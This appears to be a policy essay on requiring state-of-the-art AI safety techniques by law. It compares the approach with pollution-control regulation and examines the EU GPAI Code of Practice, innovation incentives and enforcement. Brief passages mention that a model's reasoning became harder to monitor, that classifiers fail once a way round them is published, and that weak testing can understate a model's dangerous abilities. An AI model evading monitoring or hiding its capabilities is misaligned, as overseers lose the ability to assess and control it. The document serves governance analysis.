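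Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics of the older rules argued that companies had followed design requirements without examining the safety of the whole system. For AI, safety cases are attractive mainly because they are flexible. The developer in the running example could use the filter, the classifier or a new method from an automated search, and a regulator would not have to decide which was best.

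A convincing argument may be wrong. Testing can't confirm a yearly risk as low as one in ten million, for the reasons given earlier, so the developer has to rely on reasoning. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the real yearly risk is one in a thousand. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is 100 times the target. To meet the target, the developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure that its argument was sound, which few people could honestly claim about a technology they only partly understand.

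Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners consider them so. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. An honest developer of such a system might be unable to write an adequate safety case. The regulator would then have to block the model or accept an argument it didn't believe, and it would face strong commercial pressure to accept. A duty to use the best available techniques avoids that choice, but it may allow a dangerous model onto the market.

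### False assurance

Critics also claim that safety cases create a false sense of security, since few people can write or review them well. Requiring techniques that work poorly could have the same effect. If the law requires a filter, customers may assume that a model with the filter is safe and stop taking their own precautions.

A mandated filter can fail to make users safer if companies that build products on the model drop their own checks in response. Suppose a model succeeds at 8% of dangerous tasks, and a company's own check halves that rate to 4% for its users. The law then requires the developer to add a weak filter, which costs $2 million and lowers the model's rate to 4%. If the company drops its check because the model now has an approved filter, the rate for its users is still 4%, so the developer's spending has not made them safer. A filter that lowered the model's rate to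 1% would make users safer even if the company dropped its check.

Once most AI-generated images carry a mark, people may also wrongly assume that any unmarked photograph is genuine. Someone who wants to deceive them can use a system that doesn't add marks, or find a way to remove the mark. A law requiring marks might therefore make the remaining fakes more convincing.

This is a good argument against exaggerating what a technique does, but a weaker one against requiring it. Banning or ignoring every imperfect technique would expose people to the harms these techniques do prevent, and companies already advertise safeguards that no law requires. A regulator can reduce misplaced trust by preventing companies from treating compliance as proof of safety. The marking code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the Act. Where technically feasible, signatories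 must also tell users which technique produced a detection result, so that careful readers can give less weight to results from weak techniques.

Users would learn more from the error rates. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, commented on a draft of the marking code and proposed that signatories publish summaries of their test results. The final text requires signatories to test and report on how well their marks perform, but does not expressly require them to publish the results. A newspaper editor who checks a photograph and finds no watermark may therefore not know how often the detector misses one.

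## Keeping the requirement up to date

Even a well-tested technique goes out of date when researchers find something better or attackers learn to get around it. To keep the requirement current, lawmakers can revise a fixed text on a schedule, have officials decide afresh for each permit or product, or require the state of the art without specifying which techniques qualify.

| Method | Who does the work | How fast the requirement changes | What a firm can know in advance |
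|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, revised on a schedule | A central body, with experts from industry and government | At each revision, plus the time allowed for compliance | Almost everything, until the next revision |
| Fresh decision for each permit or product | The applicant prepares the case and an official decides | With each new application | Little before the decision, and its exact limits afterwards |
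| Open reference to the state of the art | Each firm, and later any official or judge who disagrees with it | In law, as soon as a better technique is available | The general standard, but not which techniques will meet it |

Suppose the inventor of the training-data filter publishes it in January 2027 and other researchers replicate the result by June. If a committee revises its text every two years and stopped taking evidence for its July 2027 edition in autumn 2026, it can't require the filter until July 2029. A regulator who approves each model separately could require it from June 2027. Under a state-of-the-art clause, the inventor's rivals should start using the filter that June without waiting for instructions. But a rival that disagrees with the research, or never reads it, will carry on without the filter until challenged by an official.

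An open reference can therefore be the slowest of the three if nobody enforces it. The American duty on offshore drilling technology was also open-ended, and it had little effect for decades.

Individual decisions have a different timing problem. A company building a large American plant gets its permit before construction, when it can still change the design. If an AI regulator examined only finished models, a developer might spend $100 million on training before learning that it needed the filter. To prevent this, the regulator would have to decide before training began, when nobody could yet test the model's abilities.

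### Scheduled revision in EU pollution law

The EU aims to revise the reference document for each industry within eight years of the previous version. Once the Commission publishes new conclusions on the best available techniques, existing plants have four years to comply, while new plants must comply from the start.

For large combustion plants, the six-year revision described earlier and the four-year compliance period took more than ten years in total, ending in the summer of 2021. The European Environmental Bureau's average of 12.2 years is longer because it is measured from the date of the plant data. If new conclusions took effect every eight years, the data behind them would be about 12 years old when they took effect and about 20 years old by the time they were replaced.

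Some of this delay is useful. Operators need time to order equipment and install it during a planned shutdown, and a company that has just paid for a catalyst knows it probably won't need a better one for several years. But the company has no legal reason to improve in the meantime, even if a much better catalyst comes on sale.

The Bureau complains that officials have no tools for speeding up the exchange of information. It suggests collecting data only from plants with good techniques, and asking the operators of the best ones to say early whether they could meet the strict end of the existing range. This would save time, but the working group would learn less about what older plants can achieve, and their operators would have better grounds for calling the new limits unrealistic.

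When legislators revised the directive in 2024, they tried to make the documents more forward-looking. Previously, techniques not yet in industrial use appeared in a separate chapter, outside the binding conclusions. Under the amended definition, which EU-BRITE quotes, the conclusions also cover these "emerging techniques". Legislators also created an innovation centre, INCITE, to follow their development. Plants need not match the performance figures for emerging techniques, which are only indicative, but a steelmaker planning a new furnace can see from them what the next version of the documents might require.

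According to the Bureau, operators' environmental management systems must also include objectives for continuous improvement, and energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement should produce plans for their long-term transformation by 30 June 2030. These changes give companies earlier warning but don't speed up the working groups.

An AI regulator could adopt the concept of an "emerging technique" with fairly little effort. It could list the filter as soon as the inventor published it, noting that the drop from 8% to 1% was measured on one model. Rivals would not have to use the filter yet, but they could plan for it when designing their next training run.

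### Existing plants and models

Many rules give old plants a weaker limit as well as more time to comply, as the EU does for nitrogen oxides from coal plants. Fitting a catalyst to an old boiler can cost more than designing it into a new one, and the owner relied on an earlier permit when investing. But the difference gives owners a reason to keep old plants running.

Suppose an old plant emits 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre and costs $60 million a year to run. A new plant would cost $55 million a year, including construction, and emit 110. A catalyst would reduce that to 80 for another $8 million a year.

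| Rule | Cheapest choice for the owner | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Build the new plant without a catalyst, at $55 million | 110 |
| Limit of 85 for new plants only | Keep the old plant, at $60 million | 150 |
| Limit of 85 for all plants, if a catalyst for the old one costs $12 million a year | Build the new plant with a catalyst, at $63 million | 80 |

In this example, applying the limit only to new plants leads to more pollution than having no limit. Applying it to every plant works best, but is hard on an owner whose plant is only a few years old. A compromise is to give old plants a deadline for meeting the new limit. The shorter the deadline, the less an owner gains by postponing replacement.

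Leniency towards existing products does less damage in AI because developers replace models much sooner than power companies replace boilers. If a model has six months left on sale, retraining it with the filter would cost $102 million for six months of protection. It would make more sense to require the filter in the next model and the $500,000 output monitor in the current one. The EU's AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

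A developer could still avoid the filter by continuing to train its old model, which has already learned from the dangerous documents, and selling each version as an update instead of training a new model. American air pollution law deals with similar behaviour by treating a major change to an old plant much like a new plant. An AI regulator would have to decide how much extra training counts as a major change, and developers would have a reason to stay just below that amount.

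Updated requirements are even harder to apply to models that anyone can download. A developer can add a monitor to a model on its own servers at any time, but it can't change copies that other people already have. So any technique the regulator wants in a downloadable model has to be there at release.

### The Code's timetable

The EU's Code for AI models combines all three methods. Its text is fixed until someone revises it, many of its measures refer to the state of the art, and each company reports on its own models. It also sets deadlines for companies to review their own work.

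Under Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's text, a signatory must assess its safety framework at least every 12 months after placing its model on the market. It must reassess the framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined it, such as a serious incident with a similar model or a safety mitigation that has become much less effective. The assessment must consider how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Any update must keep the framework at least state of the art and include a record of what changed and why.

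Measure 7.6 applies to individual models and requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies, the signatory can skip an update only if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last report, or if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month.

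A signatory must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example is a material improvement in the state of the art of model evaluation. Suppose a company's framework allows its model to succeed at no more than 8% of dangerous tasks, and its tests find a rate of 8%. A university then publishes a method that raises this to 20%. The company must reassess the model within a reasonable time, without waiting for its next six-monthly report, and then reduce the risk.

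Suppose instead that in March the university publishes a better filter. The company's model still succeeds at 8% of the tasks, so its safety case is no weaker and Measure 7.6 doesn't require an update. The yearly framework assessment might cover the new filter, but it only has to cover whether the company's measures are appropriate for its risks and whether the company has followed them. A company could complete the assessment without comparing its mitigations with anyone else's. The Code therefore leads companies to adopt better tests faster than better mitigations.

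The deadlines are strictest for changes that a company makes itself. For instance, if it gives new tools to a model already on the market and this materially weakens the safety case, it must finish the new assessment before customers can use the tools. The Model Report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and any new mitigations it plans for later versions. If officials read the report in time, they can object to a plan before the company has spent money on it.

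### Who updates the Code itself

Companies can update their own frameworks and reports, but not the Code itself. In July 2025, its chairs advised the Commission to review it at regular intervals, for example every two years, so that companies could plan ahead. These reviews could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process. The chairs also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only "in very rare and exceptional cases". Between updates, they wanted the AI Office to provide continuous guidance.

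The AI Act sets no timetable for reviewing the GPAI Code of Practice. Article 56(8), quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, only requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" reviews "as appropriate". But in its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years, so the first is due by about July 2027. The Commission also says the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for updates, but doesn't mention an emergency procedure.

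So far the AI Office has relied on interpretation. It meets signatories in a taskforce, and their fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered how companies should monitor models after release. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the office explained that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, and that the results feed into the risk assessment. The office also restricted "marginal risk" clauses to exceptional circumstances, with strict conditions on evidence and procedure. These clauses let a company judge its model by how much danger it adds to what is already on the market. If companies could use them freely, one careless release could lower the standard for everyone.

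In October the Commission published longer guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. Neither document amends the Code. But signatories recognise in recital (i) that they must interpret the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, so new guidance can have much the same effect as an amendment.

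The people who write guidance can keep it current only if they follow new developments. The chairs warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the latest AI developments and consider what they meant for its work, and recommended a special unit. The AI Act's scientific panel, whose members the European Commission appointed in June 2026, may do part of that job. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in November the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

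### Six doublings between reviews

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Researchers measure this length by the time a skilled person would need. If the trend continued, the growth between two updates would be:

growth = 2^(months between updates / 4)

| Interval | What is due | Growth in task length |
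|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Updated Model Report | 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times |
| 12 months | Framework assessment | 2^3, or 8 times |
| 24 months | Review of the Code | 2^6, or 64 times |

Suppose the best models can complete one-hour tasks at one review, and the next review is two years later. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, their successors could complete 64-hour tasks by the next review. With a doubling every seven months, the figure would be about 11 hours.

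These figures measure capability, not how quickly safety practices age. Some practices, such as encrypting a stored model or bringing in independent testers, may last for years. Others can fail suddenly, as a classifier does when someone publishes a way round it. Still, a 64-fold increase in task length means that the chairs were writing the Code for models much weaker than those it will cover by 2027.

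Techniques can also weaken as models change. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model's written reasoning became less useful for monitoring. Under Measure 7.5 of the Code, signatories should tell the AI Office about changes that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. A company that had relied on reading its model's reasoning would then have to show that its other safeguards were enough.

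### Are open references too vague?

Under a state-of-the-art clause, a company may learn exactly what the law required only when an official accuses it of falling short. Critics consider this unfair, because people should be able to know their duties before they act. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* discusses the philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60, but everyone can understand a limit of 55.

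The comparison with speed limits is a weaker objection for AI than it seems, because a speed limit has to guide millions of drivers, while the strictest AI rules apply to a few companies. Those companies employ many of the people who write the relevant research, so they are better placed than most officials to know which tests are best. The judges in Kalkar also thought some uncertainty was acceptable if it kept safety rules current.

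Precise wording can also show people how to evade a rule. The same paper describes the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never legally "in orbit". The Soviets did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979. Similarly, if a rule named one filter, a developer could install that filter and leave out anything else that safety required.

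The complaint about fairness is strongest when a regulator judges an old decision by new knowledge. Lawmakers can prevent this by setting a cutoff date for the research that counts. For a technique that developers must apply before training, the cutoff could be the day training begins. If researchers replicated the filter in June, a developer that started training in March could leave it out, but one that started in August could not. Developers might rush to start before a replication they expected, but they would know which research they had to follow.

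Another objection is that open references let private bodies make law. This is clearly a danger when a law refers to the latest edition of a named private standard, because the standard's writers can then change companies' legal duties without a vote in parliament. Legislators can keep control by naming a particular edition, but then the requirement becomes outdated. A state-of-the-art clause names no standards body, and a judge can treat private standards as evidence and reject those that are too weak.

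That answer works better for an industry with many independent engineers than for AI, where best practice under the Code is whatever a dozen or so providers accept. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that still depend partly on the providers' own criteria. Companies decide, for example, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy, or shared list, of such choices. Companies would still make the choices themselves, but outsiders could see them and criticise, for example, a company that stopped testing after a week.

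Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather have fewer new rules. He agrees that rules tied to one technology age badly, and blames the heavy procedures American agencies must follow to change them. Agencies therefore turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which he considers less transparent and less accountable than proper rulemaking. He prefers general legal principles, such as liability for harm, which judges can adapt to new technology case by case. A state-of-the-art clause has some of the same flexibility. But judges can adapt liability only after someone has been harmed and sued, which is little help against a disaster that has never happened.

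His criticism of guidance applies to the AI Office, which works out what the Code means in meetings with the companies that signed it. The office publishes reports afterwards, so the process isn't secret, but outsiders have less chance to influence the result than they had when the Code was drafted publicly. The two objections partly conflict, because detailed guidance makes an open reference less vague by giving officials more power to decide what it means. A developer unsure whether it needs the filter would probably welcome a clear answer from the AI Office, even if no parliament had voted on it.

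## Effects on innovation and on the sharing of safety techniques

A requirement to use the best available technique can lead firms either to hide their safety research or to promote it. Regulators need to hear about better techniques to keep the requirement current, but a firm that invents one may stay silent if disclosure would make it compulsory, because the firm would then have to pay for it in every later product. However, its rivals would have to pay too, and if that is worth more to the firm than the technique costs, the firm has a reason to disclose it.

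### When an inventor gains from publishing

Suppose a developer has invented the training-data filter but has not yet used it in a product, and knows that the regulator will require the filter from everyone once it is public. The developer gains from publishing if

R + L > C

where R is the extra profit it makes because its rivals' costs rise, L is its income from licensing the filter, and C is its own added cost. Each developer trains one model a year, so C is $2 million. The inventor has four rivals. When their costs rise, they raise their prices and lose some customers to the inventor, which gains 10 cents of profit for every dollar added to their costs.

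| Situation | R | L | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is free to use and costs everyone $2 million | $0.8 million | 0 | $2 million | Hide it |
| The inventor also charges each rival $500,000 for a licence | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million | Publish it |
| The filter is free, but costs each rival $6 million because their training data is messier | $2.4 million | 0 | $2 million | Publish it |
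| The filter is free, and the inventor already uses it in every model | $0.8 million | 0 | 0 | Publish it |

Publishing also reveals something about how the inventor trains its models. It bears this loss, D, even if the regulator never acts. If p is the chance that publication leads to a rule, and rivals buy licences only when they have to, the condition becomes

p × (R + L − C) > D

In the licensing case, R + L − C is $1 million. If D is $400,000, the inventor should publish only if the chance of a rule is above 40%. A regulator that rarely updates its requirements therefore discourages even inventors who would profit from an update from publishing. The regulator could reduce D by examining the details in confidence. In the first case, where the inventor would lose from a rule, a regulator that updates its requirements promptly makes secrecy more attractive.

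The formula leaves out motives that matter in practice, such as a researcher's wish for recognition or for other companies to use her work. It also applies only to techniques that add cost. Someone who invents a cheaper and equally safe method need not fear a stricter rule, and recital (f) of the EU's Code supports using such a method.

### Models of strategic innovation

Economists call the incentive to hold back the "ratchet effect", because each improvement leads the regulator to tighten the standard. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models a regulator that wants a cleaner technology but can't commit to a standard in advance. The industry decides jointly how much to invest and knows more than the regulator about what it could invent. It therefore has a reason to invest too little, since the regulator may relax the standard if it sees poor results.

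Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, added competition between firms, because an industry that acts as one has no rivals whose costs it could raise. In his model, the regulator announces a standard and each firm chooses how much to innovate. The regulator then revises the standard in light of the results to maximise public welfare, and the firms compete for customers. Innovation makes compliance cheaper for the firm that invests, but it also leads the regulator to raise the standard, which increases costs for that firm and its rivals.

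Puller calculated the outcome for a monopoly and for two identical competitors. In the table, a standard of 0.90 means firms must remove 90% of the harm caused by each unit they produce.

| Market | Can the regulator commit to a standard? | Standard | Innovation per firm | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly | No | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
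| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist stops innovating when the regulator can't commit to a policy. Two competing firms keep innovating, because if one held back, its rival might still innovate and raise the first firm's costs. If one firm's compliance costs are roughly two to three times the other's, the lower-cost firm innovates more when the regulator can't commit than when it can.

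The result depends on the innovator keeping its advantage. When each firm can use 40% of the other's technology for free, innovation per firm drops from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80% it drops to zero. This is a problem for AI safety, because the public wants good techniques to spread quickly. Licensing is one solution, since it lets rivals use the filter and still pays the inventor.

Puller assumed that everyone has full information, and he declined to generalise from his results because they are sensitive to the equations he chose. The results are better evidence that both incentives exist than of how strong they are in any real industry. He also warned that firms can use a joint research venture to suppress innovation if all their research goes through it. That is harder to do if each firm is also free to do its own research, which is a good reason for AI companies to keep their own safety teams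 as well as their joint forum.

In his main examples, firms promote a stricter rule. In 1990 the oil company Unocal applied for a patent on less-polluting petrol. The following June it showed California's air regulator that refiners could make such changes fairly cheaply, but did not mention the patent. In November 1991 the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with it. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties. Courts later ruled that it could charge refiners who infringed the patent 5.75 cents a gallon. The Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against Unocal in 2003. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by asking anyone who recommends a technique to declare their patents and licence terms first.

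The chemical company DuPont spent over $400 million on substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and then supported international limits on CFCs. Its smaller competitors were far behind. Some analysts thought DuPont mainly wanted to win back a market in which prices were falling. Even if they were right, the limits reduced a real danger, so a regulator shouldn't reject a proposal just because its sponsor would profit.

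### How American regulators forced cleaner cars

California first tried to control car exhaust by waiting for somebody to demonstrate a device before requiring one. Independent companies developed four devices, but according to a magazine article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), carmakers used none of them and commercialised their own technology instead. Many of the independent companies left the field, complaining that the process was too unreliable to justify further investment. Requiring only technology that has already been demonstrated can therefore reduce the number of developers working on new technology.

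The federal government also sued the carmakers, accusing them of colluding to keep clean technology off the market, according to course materials from MIT OpenCourseWare. The companies settled in 1969 by agreeing not to exchange unpublished information on pollution controls. *Establishing the State of the Art*, a study of the years 1970 to 1977, reports that because the companies were forbidden to share research, nobody knew how far the technology had advanced.

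Congress nevertheless ordered drastic cuts in car emissions in 1970. The EPA could suspend the standards for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them, so between 1972 and 1975 it held hearings and its own staff assessed the technology and established what the state of the art was. A regulator might avoid the antitrust problem that Ball raised for AI companies in the same way, by questioning each company and combining the answers, provided it has the staff to understand them.

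Congress let carmakers choose the technology. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reports that the deadlines were delayed, but manufacturers introduced a catalyst for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in 1975 and one that also removed nitrogen oxides in 1981. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed the new equipment when each set of standards took effect. The law thus both pushed the industry to develop catalysts and made nearly every company use them.

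Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) studied the introduction of these controls. Their *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compared the emissions law with the Department of Transportation's 1969 airbag mandate and argued that how officials implement such a policy strongly affects which technologies firms develop and how widely those technologies spread. Two cases can't show how often technology forcing works. It is also unclear whether the delays occurred because the first deadlines were too ambitious or because companies deliberately moved slowly, as the ratchet effect would predict.

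Even spreading an existing technique requires some invention. In a separate paper on nitrogen oxide controls, Popp found that countries that regulated later still produced their own inventions, and that their power companies bought equipment from domestic firms. American inventors built on earlier foreign patents. A developer required to adopt the training-data filter would probably have to adapt it to its own data, and might improve it.

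### Sulphur scrubbers before and after 1990

The history of the sulphur scrubber provides better numbers. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) draws on patents, research budgets, plant records and interviews. Power stations in London had scrubbers as early as 1926, and the American government began funding research in 1955. Yet inventors filed no more than four relevant American patents a year before 1970, when Congress passed national standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards.

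Taylor and colleagues found that new and expected laws explained 64% of the variation in one set of patents and 39% in a broader set, where public research spending explained only 4%. The researchers had to decide in which years inventors were responding to a law, and those decisions could have inflated the first two figures. They also had no data on private research budgets. But the jump in patents after 1970 is too large for these problems to explain, and patents peaked again in 1988, when inventors expected an acid rain law that Congress had failed to pass the year before.

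Compulsory use also made scrubbers cheaper. At 88 American plants, each doubling of experience cut operating costs by 17%. The capital cost of a standard scrubber halved over about 20 years, with most of the drop before 1990.

Researchers also began to work together more across organisations. The EPA sponsored a regular conference on sulphur control from 1973. Before the strict rule of 1979, 20% of co-author links in the conference's papers connected different kinds of organisation, such as a power company and a university. That share grew substantially in the 1980s, although expectations of an acid rain law may also have contributed. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed considered the conference essential, mainly because engineers exchanged practical knowledge outside the formal sessions.

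In 1990 Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits, so a plant that emitted less than its permits allowed could sell the ones it didn't need. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001) examined 180 scrubbers. Under the 90% rule of 1979, 44% of the scrubbers were rated at exactly 90% and only 17% at more. Among those installed from 1990 on at plants not covered by the older rules, 73% were rated at 95% or more.

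Popp then estimated that patents from before 1990 lowered scrubbers' operating costs but had almost no effect on the share of sulphur removed. Patents granted in a typical year of the 1990s raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points after four years. Inventors were filing fewer patents in the 1990s than before, so the policy change affected the direction of research more than its amount.

This seems to conflict with Taylor and colleagues' finding that the best scrubbers already removed 95% by 1989. The difference may be partly because Popp measured what American plants bought, and a plant that had to remove 90% had no reason to pay for more. He checked whether the older inventions had just been slow to spread, and still found almost no effect. But the 1990 law also gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90%, so trading may not explain all of the improvement.

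An AI regulator that set a limit of 1% on dangerous tasks and never tightened it could expect the same pattern, with developers finding cheaper ways to reach 1% but making little effort to get below it.

### The dispute over technique-based rules

Economists have long criticised technique-based rules for raising costs and discouraging innovation. Suppose two plants must each remove 100 tons of a pollutant, and removal costs $100 a ton at one and $1,000 at the other. Together they pay $110,000. If the plant with lower costs removed all 200 tons, pollution would fall by the same amount for $20,000. Tradable permits let the other plant pay it to do this. They also let a firm earn money for every further ton it removes, whereas a firm that already complies with a technique-based rule gains nothing by doing better and may face a stricter rule as a result.

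Defenders reply that the comparison makes the alternative look better than it is. David Driesen, as summarised by Taylor and colleagues, argued that most of these rules are performance limits that firms can meet in any way they like. He also pointed out that permits reward a plant for cleaning up only because another plant pays to avoid it, so trading may weaken the overall incentive to innovate. Wagner's defence, described earlier, is that such rules are easier to issue and enforce.

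The savings from trading mostly don't apply to AI. They depend on one plant's tons of pollution being interchangeable with another's, but a person seeking help with an attack can choose the least protected model. If one model succeeds at 8% of dangerous tasks and another at none, the public is worse protected than if both succeed at 4%. Wagner's point about issuing rules applies well to AI, but her point about enforcement is weaker here because an inspector can't see the filter in the finished model.

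The criticism about stagnation also applies to AI. A duty to use the best available technique partly answers it, since the requirement rises as methods improve, but a gradual rise may affect the kind of research firms do. A literature review, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, reports some evidence that strict, disruptive rules lead to more radical innovation, while gradually rising ones lead to small improvements. Taylor and colleagues still favour revising standards periodically, perhaps every five years, so that inventors always have a stricter standard to prepare for. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring the filter available today and announcing a much stricter limit for models trained several years later.

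Some critics would delay detailed rules. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* argues that adopting them early loses the chance to learn from experience. It cites as a model a 2004 US law that barred most rules on passenger safety in commercial spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and obtain their consent, and officials kept their power to protect everyone else. The argument is good for harms that appear early, stay small and fall on people who accepted them, but much weaker for a rare disaster that would mainly hurt bystanders. In that case, waiting may yield no information until the disaster happens.

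### Company safeguards that depend on rivals

AI companies also set rules for themselves, and a company may reserve the right to relax a safeguard if its rivals go ahead without one. The "marginal risk" clauses that the AI Office restricted in July 2026 work similarly. A company that writes such a clause can be describing its position honestly.

Suppose the filter costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected damage to the public, and a fairly conscientious developer is willing to spend up to $4 million to prevent that damage. If the developer's main rival doesn't use the filter, the developer also loses $5 million in profits to the rival's cheaper, less restricted model.

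| | The rival uses the filter | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses the filter | 4 − 2 = $2 million better off | 4 − 2 − 5 = $3 million worse off |
| The developer does not | No gain from its own filter | No gain from its own filter |

The developer should use the filter as long as its rival does. If both companies reason this way, each will keep the filter only while it trusts the other to keep it. A rumour that one of them has stopped could lead both to stop, although both would prefer to continue. Companies rarely know exactly what safeguards their rivals use, so such rumours would be hard to disprove. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that the leading companies had retreated from their promises to pause. This retreat fits the same reasoning, though the companies may have had other motives.

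A common legal minimum would remove the $5 million loss wherever the rival must also comply. The developer would then have no reason to use its escape clause for the filter, and would not need to guess what its rival was doing. A rival that cared only about profit would still comply only if it expected a penalty larger than its savings from not complying.

The legal minimum would protect only the safeguards it covered. If the law required the filter but no classifier, a company could still drop its $15 million classifier when a rival did. The company's promise would not help if the minimum were repealed, because the old incentive would return at once.

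### Research that follows the rule

Researchers tend to work on whatever the law creates a market for. In the early 1970s, American inventors filed many patents on ways to remove sulphur from coal before burning it, because power companies could comply by using cleaner coal. Commercial methods removed less than 30% of the sulphur. When the EPA adopted stricter removal percentages in 1979, filings dropped sharply, and the 1990 law didn't revive them. The shift to scrubbers was mostly sensible, because they removed more sulphur. But the EPA was also counting on coal washing to help scrubbers reach 90%, so inventors were abandoning a method that was still useful alongside them.

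Permits also redirected research. In the 1980s inventors worked on "dry" scrubbers, which removed less sulphur than the standard type but cost less. After 1990 most companies found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and install a few powerful scrubbers, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared.

Mandates could draw AI safety researchers away from important problems in the same way. The EU's Code demands more of tests than of mitigations, so a company might move staff from building filters to measuring dangerous skills. If officials judged every filter on the same 500 questions, developers would improve their results on those questions first, whether or not attackers asked similar ones. Schuett and colleagues think specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude. Officials could limit these effects by changing the questions regularly and funding research that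 no current rule requires. In the scrubber study, public funding had little visible effect on patents, but patent counts are a poor measure of research that has no commercial use yet.

### Rules that favour large firms

Large companies can send more staff to working groups, and they may welcome a requirement that small companies can't afford to meet. The filter costs 2% as much as training, so developers of smaller models pay less for it, but fixed costs are a danger to small developers. If testing and paperwork cost $3 million per model, they add 3% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 60% to the cost of a $5 million one.

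The International Center for Law & Economics also treats compliance costs as a barrier to small firms. It cites an estimated cost to small businesses of $200 billion or more over ten years, but that figure is for conflicting state privacy laws and is weak evidence of what a single safety duty would cost. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk apply to so few companies that most small developers never face them. They are harder on a newcomer close to building such a model, which must meet standards that its established competitors helped to define.

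A developer can get a rule it likes without lying to the regulator. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) combines a formal model with a study of American health and safety standards. It finds that companies sometimes seek stricter standards for their own products, and can obtain them by choosing which scientific information to give the regulator. A developer could, for example, submit accurate test results showing how well its patented filter works and leave out equally good results from a free alternative.

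Puller mentions that American officials setting refrigerator standards in 1998 worried that requiring an efficiency only the leading firm had achieved would harm competition. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking competitors and universities for evidence, and by accepting any technique that performs as well as the recommended one. Letting small developers share a testing service would lower their fixed costs without lowering the standard.

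A rule that drives a company out of the market may still benefit the public. In some versions of Puller's model, the regulator sets a standard so high that the weaker firm closes, and the gain from less pollution outweighs the loss of competition. If a developer leaves because it can't afford a filter that prevents serious harm, the rule is working as intended. But the regulator should look for another technique or a lower fee when the developer leaves because a competitor charges $50 million for a licence.

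## Checking and enforcing compliance

Whether a purely commercial developer obeys a duty to use the best safety techniques depends on how likely officials are to notice a breach, what they must prove, and how large the penalty is. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies but fined none.

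### How a case would proceed

Suppose a signatory to the Code reports that its new model succeeds at 8% of dangerous tasks, the highest rate its framework allows. Its testers gave the model each task once, in plain language. They would have found a rate of 20% if they had used a published method that rivals already use.

The AI Office already has some evidence in the signatory's Model Report. Under the Code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission, the signatory must explain in the report why the risk is acceptable and how testers drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. An official who reads the samples might notice that the testers asked the model each question only once. But the signatory runs the tests, so an honest and complete report can still give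 the wrong rate.

Officials may also learn of a problem from an incident report. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. Employees can write to the AI Office anonymously, and firms that build products on another company's model can file complaints, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but it doesn't cover the duties of model providers. The Act's scientific panel can send the Commission an alert if a simple majority of its members agree, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

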